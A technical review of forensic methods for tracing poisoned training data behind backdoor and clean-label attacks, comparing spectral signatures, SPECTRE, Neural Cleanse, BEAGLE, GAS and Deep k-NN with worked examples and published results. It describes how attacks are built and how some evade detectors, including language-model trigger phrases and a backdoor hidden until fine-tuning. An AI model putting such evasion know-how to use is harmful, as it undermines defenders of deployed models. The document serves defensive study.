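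- Convex Polytope, a triggerless image attack that surrounds the target in feature space much as Bullseye Polytope does (0.2%)

The measure of success was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every poisoned sample ranks above every clean one and close to the share of poison in the data if the ranking is random. For each attack, the table gives the lowest and highest averages across its variants.

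| Attack | GAS | Influence functions | Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 0.88–1.00 | 0.35–0.85 | not tested |
| Image backdoor | 0.74–1.00 | 0.04–0.17 | not tested |
| Film reviews | 0.99–1.00 | 0.002–0.007 | not tested |
| Convex Polytope | 0.85–0.96 | 0.07–0.15 | 0.03–0.21 |

GAS and influence functions receive the same information about the event, so the very large difference between their results reflects the methods themselves. The comparison with Deep k-NN isolates the method less well, because Deep k-NN was not given the input the attacker had targeted or the label the attack produced. It was, however, designed for this specific attack, and Hammoudeh and Lowd reported the best of the three settings they tried.

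The label alone would have closed only a small part of the gap in precision between Deep k-NN and GAS. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite a figure from the original Deep k-NN paper that the defence removes 4.3% of clean data on average when facing Convex Polytope. In a training set like theirs, with 25,000 images in five classes, that would be about 1,070 clean images. Even if Deep k-NN also found all 50 poisoned ones, its precision would be under 5%. Restricting it to the attacker's class would reduce the number of clean images removed to about 210, if they are spread evenly across the classes, and raise precision to 19% at best. GAS removed about 33 poisoned images and 5 clean ones, a precision of roughly 87%.

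That last result also shows a limit of GAS, which found only 65% of the poison. GAS ranks samples, and someone has to decide where to cut off the ranking. Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the top-ranked samples, retrain, and stop as soon as the model no longer makes the mistake. This repairs the model while losing very little clean data, but it leaves poison behind whenever removing only some of it is enough to stop the attack. An investigator who wants to find everyone who supplied poison would have to go further down the ranking and accept more false positives.

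An attacker who knows about GAS can weaken it a little. Hammoudeh and Lowd modified Convex Polytope so that the poison would also score low on GAS, and the area under the curve fell from 0.73 to 0.68. (The starting point is lower than in the table because this version of the attack needs so much memory that they had to scale it down.)

Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that their method, GAS, may fail when poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because the poisoned samples are then too common to stand out. Shan and colleagues ran their dirty-label attacks at that rate. The highest rate Hammoudeh and Lowd tested was 5%, where GAS still scored 0.98 on the image backdoor. Neither team tried the other's tool, so their papers don't show which is better for a given attack.

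### Who has checked these results

In both papers, the researchers compared their own method with rival methods and chose the attacks and settings for the comparison. Shan and colleagues also chose how to turn each defence into a forensic tool, and the defences might have done better if adapted differently.

The conflict of interest is not entirely one-sided. Shan, Zheng and Zhao, three of the four people behind the traceback tool, had also co-written Neural Cleanse, so they knew that defence well and had little reason to make it look bad. Zheng, Zhao and the fourth, Bhagoji, had also co-written the paper on physical backdoors and had already seen Neural Cleanse fail against that attack. Spectral signatures, Deep k-NN and the norm-based filter came from other groups.

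Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to an independent check in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. While developing a method for models that many participants train together, they tested both the traceback tool and GAS. They found that both perform "suboptimally" even in ordinary training when some classes have many more samples than others. They had a rival tool of their own to promote, so this is not a neutral test either.

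The finding is plausible, though. In their own setting, Jia and colleagues observed that an honest participant with a lot of data from one class pushes the model towards giving that label to any input. By the same logic, a large collection of genuine ship photos makes a model more likely to label a frog as a ship, so a tool that looks for the causes of this mistake may pick out genuine photos along with the poison. CIFAR-10 has equal classes and ImageNet nearly equal ones, so most of the tests by Shan and colleagues would not have revealed the problem. The traceback tool has also failed on models that complete code. Its precision of 98% or more is therefore a result for balanced classification data. An investigator with an unbalanced dataset should first plant some poison in a copy of it and check whether the tool can find it.

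## Spectral signatures: tracing backdoors by unusual directions in feature space

Spectral signatures follows the post-hoc workflow, so an investigator can run it almost unchanged after an attack. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents it as a way to clean a dataset before retraining. The method scores every training sample by how unusual it is among samples with the same label.

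### How the method scores samples

The method looks for a group of samples that sits apart from the rest of its class in feature space:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the position φ(x) of every sample in feature space.
2. Take the samples with one label and calculate their average position, μ.
3. Subtract μ from each position, so that the class is centred on zero.
4. Find the direction v in which the centred positions vary most.
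5. Give each sample the score ((φ(x) − μ) · v)², its squared distance from the centre along v.
6. Flag the samples with the highest scores, and repeat steps 2 to 6 for the next label.

A trigger is enough on its own to determine the label, so training makes the network respond to it strongly. The direction v should therefore point towards the poisoned examples. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find them.

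For example, a two-dimensional feature space might contain ten images labelled "speed limit", of which eight are genuine and two are stop signs with a yellow square.

| Images | Positions | Centred positions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (0, 1), (4, 1) | (−2, −1), (2, −1) | 1 |
| 3 clean | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | (−1, −2), (0, −2), (1, −2) | 4 |
| 3 clean | (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 2) | (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) | 0 |
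| 2 poisoned | (1, 6), (3, 6) | (−1, 4), (1, 4) | 16 |

The average position is (2, 2). The centred positions have a variance of 1.4 horizontally and 4.6 vertically, so v is vertical and the score is the square of the centred vertical coordinate. The poisoned images have clearly higher scores than the rest.

Now suppose the clean images are spread twice as widely from left to right. The horizontal variance rises to 5.0, the vertical variance is still 4.6, and v becomes horizontal. The poisoned images are as far above the clean images as before, but the scores now depend only on horizontal position. The poisoned images therefore score 1, behind six clean images that score 4 or 16.

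The spectral signatures method missed few poisoned images in the original tests. Tran and colleagues planted 18 backdoors in CIFAR-10, using triggers as small as one pixel. When they added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 clean ones, the method missed 19 of 9,000 poisoned images across the 18 backdoors. When they added 250, it missed 116 of 4,500, and about half of those came from one backdoor that worked only 74% of the time.

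### Why small amounts of poison are hard to find

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, which must be under one half. Let Δ be the distance between the average clean sample and the average poisoned one, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The two groups are separable if

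Δ² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The required distance is therefore σ√(6/ε), which grows as the poison becomes rarer. For a class with 5,000 clean images, the required distances are as follows.

| Poisoned images | Share of the class | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 8.1σ |
| 250 | 4.8% | 11.2σ |
| 125 | 2.4% | 15.7σ |
| 5 | 0.1% | 77.5σ |

One reason is that the method works only if the poison determines v. The poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two groups. Halving the amount of poison roughly halves this contribution, while the natural variation among clean images stays the same. Once the natural variation is larger, v points somewhere else, as in the stretched example.

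The other reason is that some clean samples always lie far from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most σ²/t² of a group lies further than t from its average in any given direction. To keep that share below ε, the cutoff has to be about σ/√ε from the average, and the poison has to lie beyond it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of the original tests, with aeroplanes labelled "bird", the method worked even though the published statistics imply that the poison was only about 4σ away, half the distance the condition requires.

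For an investigator, the guarantee is also weaker than the word "separable" suggests. The term means that some cutoff exists which fewer than ε of the clean samples exceed and fewer than ε of the poisoned samples fall below. With 500 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, at least 455 poisoned images would be above that cutoff, but up to 454 clean ones could be too. The theorem therefore guarantees a recall of about 91% but a precision of only about 50%.

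In later experiments, the method was much less reliable than the original tests suggested. As expected, it found a smaller share of the poisoned images when there were fewer of them. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) ran it against a one-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10, with trucks labelled "deer". It found 471 of 500 poisoned images, 103 of 250, and none of 125, although the attack with 125 images still worked 63% of the time. Results also varied with the choice of classes. In nine other pairings with 500 poisoned images each, the method found between 195 and 491.

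### Results after an attack

Shan and colleagues adapted the method simply by running it after the attack. The table gives the precision and recall they measured. The last two columns are calculated from those results, the injection rates and the number of classes, assuming classes of equal size.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Samples flagged per poisoned sample | Poisoned share of the target class |
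|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 0.97 | 50% |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 96.0% | 93.7% | 0.98 | 99% |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 93.1% | 89.8% | 0.96 | 99.6% |
| Physical backdoor | photos of volunteers | 43.2% | 67.4% | 1.6 | 50% |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 2.1% | 15.1% | 7.2 | 2% |

The method was useless against the malware backdoor. About 2% of the programs labelled harmless were poisoned, and picking from those programs at random would have matched the method's precision.

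The last column makes the good results against BadNets and Trojan less impressive. Shan and colleagues gave all the poisoned samples in each attack the same label. On ImageNet, that puts 128,000 poisoned images in a class with about 1,300 genuine ones. An investigator who flagged every image with that label would get 99% precision and 100% recall without any tool. This beats spectral signatures and roughly equals the purpose-built traceback tool. Against the physical backdoor, flagging the whole class would give about 50% precision and 100% recall, again better than spectral signatures. BadNets on CIFAR-10 is the only one of the five cases where spectral signatures clearly improve on this crude rule.

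It is also odd that the method worked at all at these rates. When half of a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups, so clean and poisoned samples get similar scores. When 99% is poisoned, the clean samples are the outliers, and the published algorithm would flag them first. Shan and colleagues may have changed the algorithm, or their injection rates may measure something other than the description suggests.

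On ImageNet, a precision of 96.0% means that about 5,000 of the flagged images were clean. The target class contains only about 1,300 clean images, so most of the false positives must have come from other classes. This could be because Shan and colleagues analysed all classes together, in which case the poison would be 10% of the data rather than 99%.

### The unexplained cutoff

The published algorithm takes an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples and flags 1.5 times that number in each class. Even if the limit equals the true count and the method finds all the poison, a third of the flagged samples in the target class are clean. Precision is then at most 67%, so this rule with the true count cannot have produced the 95.3% precision for BadNets.

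Neither the paper by Shan and colleagues nor its appendix gives the cutoff they used. The code released by their research group, SANDLab, doesn't show it either, because the README for *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* describes scripts for planting BadNets in CIFAR-10 and for running the purpose-built tool, but none for the adapted defences.

The ratios in the table show that, in the three good results, the method flagged almost exactly as many samples as were poisoned. Shan and colleagues may have used the true count to set the cutoff, or the gap between the scores of clean and poisoned samples may have been wide enough to make the right cutoff obvious. The difference matters to an investigator, who can look for a gap but does not know the true count.

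Suppose a class contains 500 poisoned images and the method ranks all of them above every clean image. Under the published rule, the result then depends entirely on the investigator's guess.

| Assumed number of poisoned images | Images flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 100% | 30% |
| 250 | 375 | 100% | 75% |
| 500 | 750 | 67% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 33% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 3,750 | 13% | 100% |

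These are best cases, since real rankings contain errors. An investigator who wants to accuse someone should use a low estimate of the number of poisoned examples and accept that some will be missing from the list.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) argues that it is almost impossible to choose a cutoff without prior knowledge such as the amount of poison. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) does not need that amount because it flags samples that score well above the class average, but someone still has to decide how far above. With the misclassified input, an investigator could use the stopping rule that Hammoudeh and Lowd used for GAS, although it would again leave some of the poison unflagged.

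### How SPECTRE strengthens the signal

SPECTRE is designed for cases like the stretched example, where natural variation hides the poison. It whitens the feature space, which means rescaling it so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the stretched example, the clean images have a standard deviation of 2.4 horizontally and 0.87 vertically. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation puts the poisoned images 5.8 units above the average clean image. No clean image is more than 1.7 units from that average, so the poison stands out again.

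The difficulty is that whitening requires the covariance of the clean samples (their variances and correlations), and nobody knows which samples are clean. Hayase and colleagues solve this in four steps:

1. **Reduce the number of dimensions.** Their network has 4,096 features, and 5,000 images per class are too few to estimate how all of these vary together. SPECTRE keeps only the k directions with the most variation, and tries different values of k to find the one that makes the suspected poison stand out most.
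2. **Estimate the clean average μ̂ and covariance Σ̂.** The algorithm repeatedly discards samples that are too extreme for a normal distribution and recalculates, so that a small amount of poison has little effect on the estimates.
3. **Whiten all the samples**, replacing each position h with h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. **Score the whitened samples** with a formula that gives more weight to directions with unusually high variance:

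score = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Every direction counts equally when α is 0, and only the top direction counts when α is very large, as in the original method. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, because large amounts of poison tend to spread over many directions and small amounts over only a few.

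In separate tests of the one-pixel backdoor, SPECTRE found all 500 of 500 poisoned images, 249 of 250, and 122 of 125. When Hayase and colleagues replaced the robust estimate in step 2 with the ordinary covariance, it found only 203 of 250 and 51 of 125.

SPECTRE can still fail. In one variant of the attack, the attacker splits the poisoned images into three groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and later uses all three pixels together to trigger the backdoor. In three of nine class pairings, SPECTRE found at most one of the 125 poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned samples before the layer they examined.

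The cutoff problem also remains. SPECTRE needs an estimate of the amount of poison, both for step 2 and to set its cutoff, which is 1.5 times that estimate. Its precision is therefore also at most 67% when the estimate is exact. But SPECTRE ranks samples well. In three attacks where Hayase and colleagues varied the number of flagged samples, it had found nearly all the poison it would ever find once it had flagged as many samples as were poisoned. An investigator with a good estimate of the count could therefore drop the factor of 1.5 and get a much cleaner list.

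### What the target label adds

The original method is designed for cases where the attacker's target class is unknown, so it flags the same number of samples in every class. If 500 CIFAR-10 images are assumed to be poisoned, it flags 750 in each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total, so its precision is at most 6.7%. An investigator who searches only the class that the model output during the attack can raise that maximum to 67%.

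SPECTRE gains less because it already tries to identify the target class by choosing the one with the highest average score after whitening. In tests by Hayase and colleagues, it chose the correct class for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time.

Knowing the target class does not help if the poisoned images have no unusual direction in feature space. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on the correct class, which contained 100 poisoned images. The method flagged 135 images. Random choice would have found about 15 of the poisoned ones, but in most class pairings the method found none. SPECTRE had a similar problem in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which concerns backdoors in small synthetic datasets that stand in for much larger ones. Its accuracy on the STL10 image collection was never above 50%, even when it searched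 only the target class.

A clean minority can also produce an unusual direction. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) objected that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether harmless outliers would fool the method. They did merge cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and the method still found all the poison planted there. But cats and dogs are both large groups, and poison is usually a small one. If one supplier provided all the night-time photos of speed-limit signs, and these made up 5% of the class, they could look much like poison in feature space.

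## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger and searching for it in the data

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, whereas spectral signatures looks for poison among the training samples. This could help when poison is rare, because a working backdoor is present in the model however few samples created it. But the method outputs only a trigger and a suspect label, not a list of samples, so an investigator needs a second step to find the poison.

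### How the method reconstructs a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut to a label. Making a clean model label every image "ship" normally requires changing a large part of each image. If the model has a backdoor for "ship", adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger.

The method needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images. It describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image at each pixel (from 0 to 1):

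x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label y, it searches for the mask and pattern that minimise the following quantity over the clean images:

ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · Σ m

The first term is low when the model f gives the altered images the label y, and the second grows with the size of the mask. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.

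This produces a candidate trigger for every label, including labels that have no backdoor. The method therefore checks whether any mask is abnormally small, using an outlier score:

score = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The method flags a label if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

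The table shows an example with invented mask sizes for ten labels.

| Label | Mask size (pixels) | Distance from median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| aeroplane | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 64 | 4 | 0.4 |
| bird | 58 | 2 | 0.2 |
| cat | 50 | 10 | 1.1 |
| deer | 54 | 6 | 0.7 |
| dog | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| frog | 66 | 6 | 0.7 |
| horse | 74 | 14 | 1.6 |
| ship | 14 | 46 | 5.2 |
| truck | 70 | 10 | 1.1 |

The median size is 60 and the MAD is 6, so the denominator is 8.9. Only "ship" scores above 2. If a larger trigger had produced a 44-pixel mask for "ship", that mask would still be the smallest of the ten, but its score would be 1.8, so the method would miss the backdoor.

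Wang and colleagues tested six models with backdoors, four made with BadNets and two with the Trojan attack. All six had a label that scored above 3, and no label in the clean versions of the models scored above 2. The method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor in one face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, and one in a Trojan model.

### From a trigger to a list of samples

The second step is to search the training images for the reconstructed trigger. Searching by pixels would often fail because the reconstruction can look quite different from the original. The table compares the two triggers in each of the six models. Its activations are averages over the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the backdoor.

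| Model | Attack | Original trigger (pixels) | Reconstructed trigger (pixels) | Activation, clean images | Activation, reconstructed trigger | Activation, original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | BadNets | 16 | 12 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 16 | 15 | 43 | 270 | 304 |
| YouTube faces | BadNets | 25 | 23 | 137 | 1,004 | 1,172 |
| PubFig faces | BadNets | 576 | 171 | 5.4 | 19 | 26 |
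| VGG faces, square | Trojan | 3,481 | 311 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 17 |
| VGG faces, watermark | Trojan | 3,598 | 574 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 14 |

In the Trojan models, the reconstructed trigger was about a tenth of the original's size and appeared in a different part of the image. It still activated the same neurons as the original, though only about half as strongly. Wang and colleagues used this similarity to build a filter for incoming images. When set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed under 2% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% in one Trojan model and 28.5% in the other.

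Shan and colleagues applied the same idea to the training data. Their version flags a training sample if its activations are close, by cosine similarity, to those of the reconstructed trigger. It sets the cutoff using a small number of clean samples. Cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the activations, which may explain why this version did well against the Trojan attack, where the original filter had struggled.

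The table gives the results. The last two columns are calculated from the precision, the recall and the sizes of the datasets.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Clean samples flagged | Clean samples in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 96.6% | about 60 | 5,000 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 91.1% | 97.2% | about 12,000 | 1,300 |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 94.8% | 97.4% | about 14,000 | 1,000 |
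| Physical backdoor | photos of volunteers | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 0% | 0% | – | – |

On ImageNet and VGGFace, most of the wrongly flagged images must again have come from outside the target class. An investigator could raise precision to at least 99% on both datasets by keeping only the flagged images with the attacker's label, but flagging the whole class would again do just as well in these two tests.

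BadNets on CIFAR-10 is a more informative test, because flagging the whole class does much worse there. The adapted Neural Cleanse beat spectral signatures on both measures and came close to the purpose-built traceback tool. If the adapted Neural Cleanse flagged clean images at the same rate in a dataset with 500 poisoned images instead of 5,000, its precision would still be about 87%.

Neural Cleanse found no trigger for the physical and malware backdoors, so there was nothing to search for in the data. This failure is less dangerous than that of spectral signatures, which produced lists of mostly clean samples, because it doesn't falsely implicate anyone.

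The malware result may also have a trivial cause. A malware detector has two labels, and two mask sizes are always equally far from their median. The MAD equals that distance, so both labels score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever their mask sizes. The standard outlier test can therefore never flag a backdoor in a two-class model. Shan and colleagues do not say whether they changed the test for this case. If they did not, the 0% is little evidence of whether Neural Cleanse could have reconstructed the trigger.

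### Removing the trigger from each sample

Two years before the traceback paper, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used reconstructed triggers to find poisoned training images, in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They considered attacks in which the trigger is a faint pattern v added to an image, such as a watermark or a slight change to a few pixels.

Their method relies on what happens when someone subtracts the pattern again. Suppose the attacker added v to photos of frogs and labelled them "ship". Without v, the model recognises a frog. A genuine photo of a ship still looks like a ship after the subtraction. The method therefore has three steps:

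1. For each pair of classes, search for a small pattern that sends at least 95% of the first class to the second when added, and changes as many labels as possible when subtracted from training images of the second class.
2. Test whether any pair needs an unusually small pattern. If so, take its second class as the attacker's target.
3. Subtract the pattern from every training image in the target class, and flag the images whose predicted label changes.

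This test is more direct than comparing activations because it checks whether each image's label depends on the trigger, and it needs no clean data. But it works only if the poisoned images are mislabelled, since a correctly labelled ship would still be a ship without the pattern. Subtracting the trigger also cannot restore pixels that a patch has replaced.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method against 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, using two networks for each attack. It identified the target class every time and found between 83% and 100% of the poisoned images. Spectral signatures found between 17% and 100% in the same tests, even though Xiang and colleagues gave that method the target class.

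The false positive rate varied much more, from 0% to 20.9% of the clean images in the target class. In the worst case, the method found 468 of 500 poisoned images and flagged about 1,045 clean ones, a precision of 31%. Retraining without the flagged images still cut that attack's success rate to 1.9%.

### Triggers that are not small patches

Both ways of searching the data need a successful reconstruction, and Neural Cleanse fails on many kinds of trigger. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao et al., 2023) tested it on groups of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, where guessing would be right half the time. It classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger was a small patch that worked on images of any class. Accuracy dropped to 53% when the patch worked on images of only one class, 55% and 45% for two photo filters that change the colours of the whole image, and 65% for WaNet, an attack that slightly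 warps the image.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods miss triggers such as a change of style because they assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern in the image. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) moves the search from pixels to the network's internal activations, looking for the class that the smallest change in activations can reach. The paper uses this method to repair models, but it could also suit an investigator well, because the result would already be in the form that the adapted Neural Cleanse compares with training samples.

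In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that Neural Cleanse, when run on a face-recognition model, tends to reconstruct the target person's face instead of the trigger. Features of that face also push the model towards the target label, and they can hide the trigger. The paper's method pushes images away from their true class instead of towards the target, and uses a model trained on clean data to screen out ordinary features.

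The improvement was large for triggers that cover the whole image. With a striped pattern, Neural Cleanse identified about 10% of the backdoored classes, while the new method identified 99% for handwritten digits and 83% for traffic signs. When the trigger was a smile, the figures were 72% and 99%. These results suggest that the new method might also work on the physical backdoor, although Sun and colleagues did not test it. They also assumed that the defender has no poisoned samples, so they did not measure whether the reconstructed triggers help find any.

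In language models, an accurate reconstruction would be particularly useful because an investigator could search the training text for the exact words. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reconstructed the three-word trigger "Tell me seriously" much better than rival methods. But a word search would miss triggers such as a biblical style or a particular sentence structure. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), which uses a language model to generate possible triggers, also considers backdoors of these two kinds.

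Even a perfectly reconstructed trigger may match nothing in the owner's data if the poison was never there. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in a published model so that it became active only after the victim trained the model further on clean data. Neural Cleanse was one of six defences that did not reliably stop the attack.

### What the attack's label adds

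An investigator who knows the attacker's label can reconstruct a trigger for that label alone, which saves time. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on the YouTube face model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels, and Wang and colleagues put a full scan of the Trojan models at up to 17 days. They also proposed a faster scan that narrows down the labels first, so for ordinary backdoors the time saved is mostly a convenience.

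Having the misclassified input matters more when the trigger works only on certain classes. Without it, the defender has to try every pair of original and target classes. With 1,283 labels and 14.6 seconds per pair, that would take about nine months on one GPU. The input usually reveals both classes, which leaves one pair to try.

The greater benefit is that the investigator can skip the outlier test. In the invented example, a mask of 44 pixels for "ship" was too large to flag, but an investigator who had seen a frog labelled "ship" would examine that trigger anyway. In the Neural Cleanse tests, when Wang and colleagues planted backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 labels in a traffic-sign model, the outlier test became unreliable because small masks were no longer unusual. The search still reconstructed the correct trigger for every affected label. The investigator can also skip the outlier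 test for the malware detector, where it cannot work at all.

However, the outlier test also guards against false triggers, because the search produces a pattern for every label, even in a clean model. If the mistake was an ordinary error, or if the search has reproduced the target's facial features, the pattern will resemble genuine features of the class, and searching the training data for it would flag genuine photos. An investigator who skips the test needs to check the pattern another way, and can use the captured input to do so.

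### Taking the trigger from the captured input

Because the captured input contains the attacker's actual trigger, the investigator can at least check whether that trigger activates the same neurons as the reconstructed one. This check would also help when a model has several triggers for the same label, because without the input, an investigator might trace the poison of a different attack. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers in one model, and a single run of Neural Cleanse found only one.

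BEAGLE goes further and extracts the trigger from captured inputs. For each backdoored model, Cheng and colleagues assume that the investigator has ten attack images and 100 clean ones, and knows both the true and the attacker's labels. They also use a generative network, which can produce realistic images of the kind the model classifies. The method repeats four steps:

1. Guess a trigger and remove it from the attack image.
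2. Use the generative network to turn the result into a realistic clean image.
3. Remove this clean image from the attack image, which gives a better estimate of the trigger.
4. Check that the clean image gets its true label, and that adding the trigger to it or to any of the 100 other clean images produces the attacker's label. Adjust both parts to reduce any errors.

The extracted triggers worked 96% of the time, compared with 45% for those from Februus, an earlier method that cuts out the part of the image that most influences the model. The tests covered ten attacks, including BadNets, Trojan, photo filters and WaNet, but not the physical or malware backdoors. An investigation may also begin with one captured image rather than ten. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes a tool, TRIM, that finds and removes triggers in incoming images using only the model's outputs and no clean images.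 TRIM is designed to protect a model in use, but the part of the image it removes could also serve as evidence.

None of these papers tests whether a trigger taken from a captured input helps find the poisoned training samples. Cheng and colleagues use their triggers to build scanners for other models and to repair the affected one. They say they do not focus on cleaning the training data and that the traceback tool has a different goal. As Shan and colleagues describe it, the adapted Neural Cleanse does not use the captured input. The missing experiment looks fairly simple. One could extract the trigger with BEAGLE, then search the training set by comparing activations or by removing the trigger from each sample.

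For the two attacks that defeated Neural Cleanse, simpler methods might be enough. Several captured malware files from the same attack would share the 128 feature values that form the trigger, and an investigator could look for harmless files with the same unusual combination. In the physical attack, the captured photo shows someone wearing sunglasses. The training set has only about 760 photos, so the investigator could check them by hand for people in sunglasses labelled with the wrong name.

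## Deep k-NN and norm-based filters: tracing clean-label poison by distance

Triggerless attacks leave no trigger to reconstruct, so an investigator has to look for the poisoned images themselves. Deep k-NN and norm-based filters do this by measuring distances in feature space. They rely on a side effect of attacks like Bullseye Polytope. When the attack moves the altered ship photos towards the target frog, they end up far from other ships and among frogs.

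### How the two filters work

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a filter that compares each training image with its neighbours:

1. Use a trained network to turn every training image into a position φ(x) in feature space.
2. Find the k other images that lie nearest to it.
3. Find the most common label among those k neighbours.
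4. Flag the image if its own label is a different one.

"Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks" compares deep k-NN with an L2-norm filter adapted from older defences. The filter computes the centre of each class, c = (1/s) · Σ φ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector of image x and s is the number of images in the class. It then flags the images with the largest distances ‖φ(x) − c‖, up to a fixed share ε of each class.

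Suppose the feature space has one dimension. Five clean frogs lie at positions 0 to 4 and five clean ships at 10 to 14. The attacker wants the network to label a frog at 2.1 as "ship", and has altered two more ship photos to lie on either side of it. The seven images labelled "ship" are centred at 9.2, and the five training frogs at 2.

| Images | Positions | Labels of the three nearest neighbours | Distance from the centre of their class |
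|---|---|---|---|
| 2 poisoned ships | 1.6, 2.6 | frog, frog, ship | 7.6, 6.6 |
| 5 clean ships | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | ship, ship, ship | 0.8 to 4.8 |
| 1 clean frog | 2 | ship, ship, frog | 0 |
| 4 clean frogs | 0, 1, 3, 4 | frog, frog, ship | 1 or 2 |

With k = 3, Deep k-NN flags both poisoned ships. It also flags the clean frog at 2, whose two nearest neighbours are poisoned. The norm filter, set to remove two-sevenths of each class, flags both poisoned ships and one frog from the edge of its class. Both false positives are labelled "frog", so an investigator who knows that the model's wrong output was "ship" can discard them.

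The choice of k matters because poisoned images can be each other's nearest neighbours. If the attacker places four poisoned ships between 2.4 and 2.6, the three nearest neighbours of each one are the other three, so all four pass with k = 3. With k = 7, most of each poisoned ship's neighbours are frogs, and Deep k-NN flags all four. But it also flags all five clean frogs, because they barely outnumber the poisoned ships.

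Peri and colleagues advise making k more than twice the number of poisoned images. Since nobody knows that number in advance, they recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. In their tests, a much larger k removed so many clean images that the retrained model became less accurate.

They also found that attacks got through more often when the frog class was small, with under 70% as many images as the other classes. Duplicating the frog images until the classes were equal in size solved this. A defender has to do this for every small class, whereas an investigator knows which two classes the attack involved and can check those.

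### The original detection rates

Peri and colleagues tested both filters on CIFAR-10 against two triggerless attacks, feature collision and Convex Polytope. In feature collision, the attacker moves every poisoned image as close as possible to the target. Each of the 16 feature collision attacks used 50 poisoned images. Each of the 102 Convex Polytope attacks put five poisoned images into a set of 500 used to fine-tune an existing network. The researchers tested only attacks that succeeded without a defence, which suits forensic use because an investigator also sees only successful attacks.

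| Attack | Filter | Poisoned images found | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision | L2-norm | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex Polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex Polytope | L2-norm | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

Deep k-NN has almost perfect recall but low precision. Against Convex Polytope, its precision averaged 34%, compared with 10% for the norm filter. Against feature collision, Deep k-NN flagged about 300 clean images, or 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so its precision was about 14%.

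The norm filter's 10% precision is the highest it could have reached, because it removes the same share of every class and all the poison is in one class. With ten equal classes, at least nine-tenths of the images it flags must be clean. The figures fit a filter that removed five images from each class, making up the five poisoned images and 45 clean ones from the other nine classes. An investigator who looked only at the attacker's class would have had a nearly perfect list. This is partly luck, because the filter removed exactly as many images per class as the attacker had poisoned. For feature collision, by the same calculation, looking only at the attacker's class raises precision from 5% to 49%.

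The label may help Deep k-NN in a similar way. Peri and colleagues plotted a case like the frog and ship example for one network, showing only the target's true class and the attacker's class. Deep k-NN found all the poison, and its only two false positives in these classes came from the target's true class, like the clean frog.

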